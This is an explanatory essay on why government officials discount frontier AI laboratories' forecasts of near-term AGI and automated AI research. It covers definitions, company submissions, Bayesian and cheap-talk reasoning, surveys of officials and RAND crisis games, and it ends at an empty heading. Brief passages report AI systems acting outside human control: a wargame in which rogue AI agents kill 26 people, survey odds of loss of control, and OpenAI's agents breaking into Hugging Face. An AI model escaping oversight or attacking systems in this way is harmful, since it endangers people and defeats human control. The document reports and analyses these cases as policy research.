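# Why governments discount frontier AI laboratories' claims of short timelines

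## What the laboratories forecast, and which officials receive the forecasts

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since early 2025, their executives have told governments in interviews and formal submissions that AI able to match or exceed human experts could arrive within a few years. Many officials have given these forecasts less weight than the companies ask for, though some have taken them into account in their planning.

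Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which could speed up progress. A short-timeline claim is a forecast that AGI, or AI able to do AI research by itself, will arrive within about five years. The two might not arrive together, because a system could run machine-learning experiments well and still do poor legal work. The companies' forecasts have shifted from mostly AGI in early 2025 to mostly automated AI research in 2026.

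### What the companies mean by AGI

Definitions of AGI differ between companies and sometimes within one. In April 2025 Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A few months earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said it required "all" human cognitive capabilities. Systems meeting these two definitions could arrive years apart. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and uses Nobel Prize winners as the standard.

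The definition of AGI has also mattered financially to OpenAI. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived (Microsoft, 2025). The two companies left the contractual definition unchanged in a joint statement of February 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his history of the clause.

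*A Definition of AGI*, a proposal on the Center for AI Safety's website, measures general intelligence across ten cognitive domains against the standard of a well-educated adult. On that scale GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. The companies have not agreed on this scale or any other. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that no clear framework for measuring progress exists and that the gap "fuels subjective claims".

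An official who hears that superintelligence is three years away now has to ask which meaning is intended. In the industry, the word usually means AI that exceeds human abilities across the board. But an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms grows*, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

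### Anthropic's submission of March 2025

Several forecasts from the start of 2025, which Axios collected at the time in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, are still unresolved. Hassabis said AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told Donald Trump just before the inauguration that the industry would deliver AGI during his term, which ends in January 2029.

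Anthropic put a more exact version in writing. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited ideas for a national AI Action Plan, and Just Security lists OpenAI, Google, think tanks, business groups and civil-society organisations among those who answered. Anthropic (2025) sent its ten pages on 6 March. They define powerful AI by four properties:

- intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
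- the use of every interface open to a person doing digital work;
- autonomous reasoning through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic's submission said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also said, more firmly, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Anthropic's website summarised the submission as saying that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If none exists by the summer of 2027, the website's forecast will have been wrong. The "could" forecast will have another half-year to run, and even then it will be hard to prove wrong because it claims only a possibility. The forecast about "this Administration" will stay open until January 2029. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its forecast therefore needs to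 specify which statement they mean.

Anthropic asked the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body then testing AI models, and to have the government's standards agency write national-security tests, with classified computing to run them on. It wanted the government to tighten export controls by ending sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, lowering the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, and spending more on enforcement. It proposed direct channels between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies, with faster security clearances for company staff. Because it projected that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts by 2027, it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. It also wanted federal agencies to look for every task in which employees process text, images,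 audio or video, and add AI to it. It asked that the Census Bureau survey people and firms about their use of AI, and that the White House examine with Congress how AI might affect the tax base.

Compulsory testing appears only in conditional form: if evidence showed critical national-security risks, the government should require developers to test for them.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* later said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, though Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. That overlap is little evidence that the White House believed Anthropic's forecast date, because an administration that expected AGI in 2050 could also want more power stations and faster procurement.

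### Forecasts of AI that does AI research

OpenAI announced its target in a livestream in late October 2025. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported two goals: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information, a technology news site, attributes the more specific date of March 2028 to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

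On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" toward its second goal, a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

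The post contains many caveats. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures because the supply of computing power and other bottlenecks will limit it. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop if it cannot safeguard a system. March 2028 is therefore a conditional goal, and so far OpenAI has evaluated its own progress.

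In *Automating AI Research*, the 4 May issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60% or more that "no-human-involved" AI research will exist by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%. He does not expect it in 2026, though he thinks a small model could train its successor from end to end within a year or two. His forecast is stronger than OpenAI's March 2028 target, which could be met in full with people still supervising.

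Clark argues mainly from public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. He gets from these results to full automation by holding that most AI research is patient engineering (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it) and that rare flashes of insight matter less. An uncreative system could therefore still advance the field, only more slowly.

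Doubters have reason to question this point, and Clark himself provides some of the evidence. He concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. When AI systems fine-tuned small models on their own, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with the 51% that human teams had reached. Move 37, the startling move that DeepMind's Go program played in 2016, is still the standard example of machine insight, and Clark counts the lack of a more impressive successor as weak evidence against his view.

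Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro, appeared a month later and should not count as a second, independent opinion. Its dated forecast extrapolates from the work of METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours two years later. Anthropic takes the recent doubling time as roughly four months, which would turn 12 hours into 96, or nearly two and a half working weeks, by early 2027. The paper therefore says that, if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". METR has said that a model able to work for at least 16 hours is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks, so the forecast is well beyond that range.

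Anthropic gives no year for recursive self-improvement and marks that stage "20XX?" on its timeline. It describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, which it thinks is unlikely; research becomes heavily automated while people still set the direction, which it says is probably where the world is heading; or AI reaches full self-improvement, which it calls plausible.

Anthropic says its models lack judgement about what to work on. Its staff took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked models for the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, with another copy of Claude as judge. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, a more sobering result that Anthropic reported in a footnote.

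### Who receives the forecasts

The laboratories' forecasts have several audiences in Washington. Until 2026 the White House's main voices on AI were David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two men from Silicon Valley who had both publicly dismissed the idea of imminent AGI in August 2025. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, from June 2026, describes what followed as Sacks stepped back and Krishnan prepared to leave. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the lead on export controls for AI models. His department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Scott Bessent at the Treasury became a contact for companies worried about AI and the financial system, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, listened to him. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ran his own technical meetings. Axios' *Anthropic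 warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company also planned to raise recursive self-improvement with Congress.

Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, openly disdained Anthropic, and one Axios source called Bessent "the more reasonable actor". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that news broke in June 2026 of Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations; that same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The quarrels were about particular models and who was in charge. They show that it means little to say "the government" believes or disbelieves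 a laboratory, though they are not direct evidence of a split over timelines.

Officials have different questions about AI because their jobs differ. A finance ministry wants to know when AI will affect growth and tax receipts, and a security agency wants to know what an adversary could do with the next model. A testing institute can report on a model it has access to, but it can say much less about AI in 2028.

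The science and technology department in London runs the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, some of them before release. The Treasury, the prime minister's advisers and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, hear the same claims. UK AISI's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast.

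The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but national governments control the security services and most of the public money. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct for frontier models, while the European Parliament wanted binding rules.

Some of the people who heard the forecasts believed them. One was Ben Buchanan, the AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House, who had no company to promote. In March 2025 he gave Ezra Klein of the New York Times an interview titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said his team had been laying a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office, and that its successors would have to address as a matter of national security and economic strength. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes him as expecting transformative AI before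 the end of the decade. That is looser than the two to three years Klein spoke of, but still clearly a short timeline. Klein complained that people who start from such a large claim have little to offer when asked what to do about it.

### Official responses, 2025 to December 2026

- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells the Paris AI summit that hand-wringing about safety will not win the AI future.
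- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- May 2025: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, says she expects AI to approach human reasoning the following year.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
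- August 2025: Sacks and Krishnan reject predictions of imminent AGI.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order, and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord.
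- 4 October 2026: Trump names the heads of a "Super Intelligence Force", the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISI, under a new name, has been informally answering to a White House office.
- 3 December 2026: Administration officials meet the accord's signatories, who agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

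## What it means to discount a forecast, and when doing so is reasonable

To discount a claim is to give it less weight than its author wants, because of who makes it or how well it fits other evidence. Officials discount every industry's forecasts, and they would manage public money badly if they did not. Deciding how much to discount the laboratories' forecasts is harder. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an official who does nothing about AGI has discounted the forecasts at all.

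### Four positions that look alike

Suppose an official hears that AGI may arrive by 2028 and changes nothing. Any of four positions could explain it:

- The official doubts the date.
- The official accepts the date but doubts the consequences, perhaps expecting offices, courts and hospitals to take decades to reorganise around the new systems.
- The official accepts both but ranks another danger higher, such as losing to China.
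- The official accepts both in private and denies them in public, for instance to avoid frightening voters or contradicting a superior.

Anyone trying to change an official's mind needs to know why the official appears to discount the forecast. Better evidence about timing could persuade someone who doubts the date. It would do little for someone who already expects AGI in 2028 but fears China more than AI, except perhaps make that person want to speed up development. An official who privately believes the forecast needs a safer occasion to say so rather than more evidence.

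Public statements seldom show which position a government holds. In December 2025 a British minister, Baroness Lloyd, wrote in a parliamentary answer that there was considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 3 February 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the longer transcript on Westminster Brief, he moves within a few sentences to economic growth and the 38 of 50 commitments the government had met in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The next speaker thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years, which he had not said. Leong had reported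 other people's date without adopting it, so his answer is consistent with any of the four positions.

Talk of a race with China is just as ambiguous. In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan of the White House described the race as a contest to have most of the world using American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI a month earlier, so he was talking about a race while doubting that AGI was near. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 and feared that China would build it first would also talk about a race.

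The hardest case to document is a government that privately accepts a forecast while publicly denying it. Outsiders might eventually learn of this through an interview like Ben Buchanan's about the Biden White House's expectations, which appeared after that administration had ended. The interview does not prove that the administration had publicly denied what it privately expected.

### How far a claim should move a sceptic

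Bayes' rule specifies how much evidence should change a belief. It uses three numbers: the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence (the prior), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The second number divided by the third is the likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. A laboratory then announces that it will. The official reckons that a laboratory would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, since investors like to hear it either way. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases, AGI is near in 100, and the laboratory announces it in 90 of those. AGI is not near in the other 900, and the laboratory announces it anyway in 540. The official therefore hears the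 announcement 630 times, and it is true 90 times:

(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

The official's belief has risen from 10% to about 14%, which is as much as a likelihood ratio of 1.5 justifies. The official has not ignored the laboratory or called it dishonest.

Now suppose the laboratory does something that would be expensive if it did not believe its own forecast (a costly signal, as opposed to cheap talk). The official thinks a laboratory would do this with probability 0.5 if AGI were near and 0.1 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 5, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.05 / 0.14, or about 36%. The act is less likely than the announcement even when the forecast is true, but it is much better evidence because few companies would do it if the forecast were false.

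A complete cynic, who thinks laboratories would make the announcement with probability 0.9 whether or not AGI is close, should stay at 10%. Such cynicism doesn't justify falling to zero, though people often treat "they would say that" as a refutation. On the original numbers, silence would also be informative, because a laboratory that declined to forecast AGI within five years would lower the official's belief to under 3%.

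The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A colleague who began at 50% would end at 60% after hearing the same announcement, so two people who agree entirely about the companies' honesty can still end up about 46 points apart.

Repeated announcements add less evidence than they seem to, because the laboratories are not independent of one another. Five such announcements from independent speakers would raise the first official's estimate from 10% to about 46%. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, points out that laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong together.

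They rate predictions of a particular year as a weak signal, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and small changes in assumptions shift the date a long way. They give high ratings to the growth of computing power, to capital investment, and to the movement of forecasts toward earlier dates across several methods. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, so a high rating does not make any particular date accurate. An official who follows this advice would put little weight on "2027" but still treat the general trend as real.

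### When a doubtful forecast still justifies preparation

An official does not have to believe a forecast to act on it. If preparing costs C and would avert a loss of L should the forecast come true, preparing pays on average when the probability p satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would avert a £20 billion loss. The threshold is then 5%, so both the official who stopped at 14% and the cynic who stayed at 10% should fund it. If the programme would avert only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10% and the cynic has no reason to prefer either course. If it costs £5 billion and averts the full £20 billion, the threshold is 25%. The laboratory's announcement would not raise the official's estimate enough to justify that programme, though the costly act would. The exact size of the discount therefore matters most for expensive measures.

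The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought US Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu together with policy experts to discuss AGI and look for "no regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that the risks could be significant even though timelines were uncertain and the concept of AGI was contested.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on the timeline. (AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) Some investments make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if the timeline is short, while a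 wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it is longer.

They also match the timing of policy to different kinds of evidence:

- Security and safety measures should respond to what systems can demonstrably do, before wide deployment, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, talent and infrastructure should continue whatever anyone believes about dates.
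- Help for workers can respond to observed effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to build the machinery for it years ahead.

The classification reduces the need to agree on a date but does not remove it. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. A six-year training programme for government AI experts would help if advanced AI arrived between 2035 and 2050, but not if it arrived in 2028. Most of the laboratories' forecasts are early enough for this problem to matter.

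C can also be larger than the amount budgeted for preparation. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large firms over start-ups, barriers to open-source development, and research that is never done. These effects are easy to leave out of C because they are diffuse. Sarma and colleagues also warn that citing a catastrophic loss can justify almost any spending, since the threshold approaches zero as L grows.

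### A test for blind spots

A reason for doubting the laboratories' forecasts is informative only if officials who rely on it would reach a different conclusion if the laboratories were right than if they were wrong. If they would doubt the forecasts either way, the reason is a blind spot. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it should not change how likely officials think the forecasts are to be right. This test applies to suspicion of hype, reliance on economic data, slow planning, thin expertise and dislike of safety advocates.

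The different answer also has to come early enough to be useful. An official who would recognise in 2031 that AGI had arrived in 2028 is sensitive to the truth, but learns it too late to prepare for it.

People who believe in short timelines should also ask what evidence would change their minds. Someone who would expect AGI within five years whatever the evidence has a blind spot as well.

One objection is that a rule that ignores the evidence for each claim can still be right most of the time. If only one in ten claims of this kind is true, an official who dismisses them all unread will be right nine times out of ten, which is a better record than many careful analysts have. Investigating claims also takes time, and officials receive a great many of them.

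An official who dismisses every claim of short timelines can be right most of the time and still leave the government worse off, because ignoring a true claim can do more harm than preparing for a false one. Suppose a government hears ten such claims, one of which is true. It would spend 1 unit preparing for each claim, and would lose 20 if the true one found it unprepared. Preparing for all ten would take 10 units, while dismissing all ten would lose 20, even though the official would be right 90% of the time. With evidence that identified the true claim, the government could prepare for that one alone and spend only 1 unit.

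This reply depends on the ratio. If the loss were only 4 units, dismissing every forecast would be a better policy than preparing for every one, which would still take 10 units. The imbalance therefore supports inexpensive precautions and better monitoring much more strongly than it supports, say, halting AI development on the laboratories' word.

Officials can guard against a blind spot by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing long-timeline assumptions if AI completes multi-week software projects on its own, or if more than half of AI research becomes substantially automated. They also caution against treating such indicators as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The two recommendations conflict slightly, but publishing the indicators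 would at least let outsiders check whether officials reviewed their assumptions when one was met.

### What officials believe, as far as surveys show

The most direct evidence is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people through professional networks and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% of respondents worked, or had worked, for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Answers were confidential, so people whose private views differed from their public ones could be candid.

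Respondents estimated when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The typical respondent thus discounted Anthropic's date of "late 2026 or 2027" by several years without dismissing it.

They agreed much less about the consequences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. About a quarter gave a probability of at least 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, and the same share were sceptical. That split is a problem for any plan to wait for a clear demonstration before acting.

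Many respondents distrusted the companies but still expected rapid progress. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another expected companies to keep manipulating the definitions of AGI to attract investment. A few rejected AGI as a basis for policy. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that nearly everyone who gave written answers thought the national security community underestimates the pace of AI. One wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still."

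That complaint also suggests that the sample missed officials who take AI less seriously. More than 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and they were describing institutions they thought were slower than themselves. An official who considers AGI a fantasy has little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on such a survey, even for $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, also published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The headline figures combine serving officials with people who have left government, and every respondent was based in the United States.

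The survey was also taken at a particular moment. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened soon after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared and closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At the same launch event, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median of 33% does not support that description.

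Earlier surveys give some idea of how prepared elected politicians felt to deal with AI, though none included questions about AGI dates. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. About 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to 74% in 2023, after it. Other events may have contributed, but the change suggests that politicians can revise their views quickly once they see a product. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), with polling by YouGov, found that 44% of members of Parliament were optimistic about AI and only 23% were confident that they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

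### Crisis exercises with officials

RAND's "Day After" AGI games put players in an imagined crisis, and RAND records how they reason. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the year to October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now mentions hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which ten to sixteen players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and gets worse or stranger in a second turn. Notetakers record what the players argue about and what they wish the government had.

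*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario that comes close to the problem officials face with the laboratories. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them quickly.

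The players' recommendations depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Players who ranked falling behind China above threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. They had all heard the same forecast, so the split shows how the ranking of dangers can drive a decision. Predd and colleagues' key takeaways do not give the number of players on each side.

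In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learn a week later that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Before they knew who was responsible, they found that the best responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were mutually exclusive. Preparing to fight China in the Taiwan Strait would destroy the cooperation needed to contain an AI spreading across the world's networks. So they looked for steps that would help in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, though many noted that most people who could do this worked in the private sector.

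The games are weaker evidence about officials than their setting suggests. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in a single run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND recruited officials partly through agencies already involved in AI and partly through recommendations, so sceptics may again have stayed away.

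Players also have to accept a game's premise, so someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away can play a convincing defence secretary for two hours and leave with the same opinion. Other exercises share this limitation. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a day-long exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, with participants from government, universities and business. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and describes recurring patterns, such as destabilising races between AI developers. Both can help show what people might do once they accept that advanced AI has arrived, but neither measures how many officials expect it to arrive.

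## Suspicion that short timelines are a sales pitch

Officials who doubt that AGI is near often doubt the people forecasting it. Those people run companies that need money, and the prospect of AGI within a few years gives investors a reason to supply it. The argument runs as follows:

- Frontier laboratories need very large sums of money.
- An enormous prize in the near future helps them raise it.
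- Outsiders cannot check whether the prize is near.
- The laboratories' forecasts therefore deserve little weight.

In 2026 the Leiden Declaration, written by a group of mathematicians and backed by more than 150 professors, told governments that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, as Mind Matters reports. That incentive is a reason to give the developers' forecasts less weight, but it leaves open whether the forecasts are true.

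### How much money the companies need

Anthropic's finances became public after it filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Its largest obligation is computing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that half is more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October was $81 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, so the company has signed contracts that assume much more growth.

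Anthropic's net loss is weaker evidence that the company needs money than its size suggests. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it came from bonds that convert into Anthropic shares. The bonds rose in value along with the company, and accountants record that rise as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million, on revenue of about $16.3 billion.

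In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, and a private placement brought the total to $107.3 billion. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, or $1.1 trillion without them. The valuation of roughly $2 trillion that circulated before the filing is less reliable because it came from unnamed investors. Press reports that OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027 also lack a named source.

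The people making the forecasts also stood to gain personally. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, though they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings.

It is less clear that investors are paying for AGI in particular. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* reports that Anthropic wrote of an "age of miracles" in its filing and called an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 probably too low. But an investor could accept all of this without expecting AGI by 2027.

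Investors can now also look at revenue. Anthropic's was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Beyond the AI hype*, an early 2025 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, put OpenAI's value at about 46 times its revenue, compared with about 12 times for software companies generally. Anthropic's listing price was about 18.5 times its annualised October revenue, though the multiple would be higher on a full year's actual revenue because the company has been growing so fast. Talk of AGI probably mattered more to fundraising when there was less revenue, but a company with $900.9 billion of commitments still needs investors to believe in several more years of rapid growth.

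Google fits the argument poorly because it can pay for research out of advertising profits, yet Demis Hassabis also expected AGI fairly soon. His "handful of years" was vaguer than Dario Amodei's two or three and seemingly a little later. That would make sense if needing money shortened forecasts, but two executives are too few to tell whether it does.

### What an interested speaker can still convey

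Crawford and Sobel's economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models this situation. A well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending the message does not in itself leave the speaker worse off, and the listener cannot verify it, so economists call it "cheap talk". But the listener knows what the speaker wants and interprets the message accordingly.

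In a simple version with invented numbers, a laboratory knows how urgently the government should prepare for AGI, on a scale from 0 to 100. The government thinks every value is equally likely and wants its effort to match the true one. The laboratory always wants 10 points more effort than the true value calls for.

The laboratory cannot usefully report exact figures. If the government took them at face value, a laboratory that knew the true value was 40 would say 50, and the government would soon learn to ignore it. A cruder message can still be informative. Suppose the laboratory says "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything above, and the government responds with the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A laboratory whose true value is exactly 30 wants an effort of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between them. Below 30 it prefers 15, and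 above 30 it prefers 65. The laboratory therefore has no reason to lie, and the government learns something, though much less than the laboratory knows.

How much the government learns depends on how far its interests differ from the laboratory's. If the laboratory wanted only 2 points of extra effort, it could credibly distinguish five levels of urgency. If it wanted 25 points or more, its claims would carry no information. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found a similar pattern among human players, whose messages became less informative as their preferences diverged.

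*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk conveys nothing when every speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. All job applicants want a higher wage, so all of them would claim to be highly able, and employers would learn nothing from the claim. Fundraising is close to this worst case, because every laboratory wants a higher valuation whatever it privately expects.

The fundraising motive also affects the forecasts that laboratories give governments. A company that is telling investors to expect AGI in 2027 can hardly tell ministers 2045, because each group can learn what the other was told. Without that constraint, a forecast made to a government could in principle be more informative than one made to investors, since a laboratory that privately expected AGI in 2045 would have less use for some of the things Anthropic requested in March 2025, such as classified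 computing for national-security tests.

Sobel describes several ways in which biased speakers can communicate more credibly. One is to rank two quantities, which under some conditions a speaker can do credibly even though nobody would believe its figure for either. An official who ignores a laboratory's predicted dates may therefore still have reason to consider its admission that its models write code much better than they choose research directions.

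Listening to more than one speaker can also help, but only if their biases are small, and rival laboratories all gain from investors' enthusiasm for AI.

The most useful exception is information that the listener can verify. In Sobel's example, a pianist with a piano in the room can prove that she plays at least as well as she claims, but not that she isn't holding back. When such proof is available and lying is impossible, the best players have a reason to demonstrate their skill, then the next best, and so on, until listeners can treat a refusal to play as a sign of weakness.

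Outsiders can check much of the evidence behind a short timeline if the laboratory lets them test its current model. They cannot check the predicted date of AGI, because that depends on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic, for instance, has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

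### Whether the companies' spending shows what they believe

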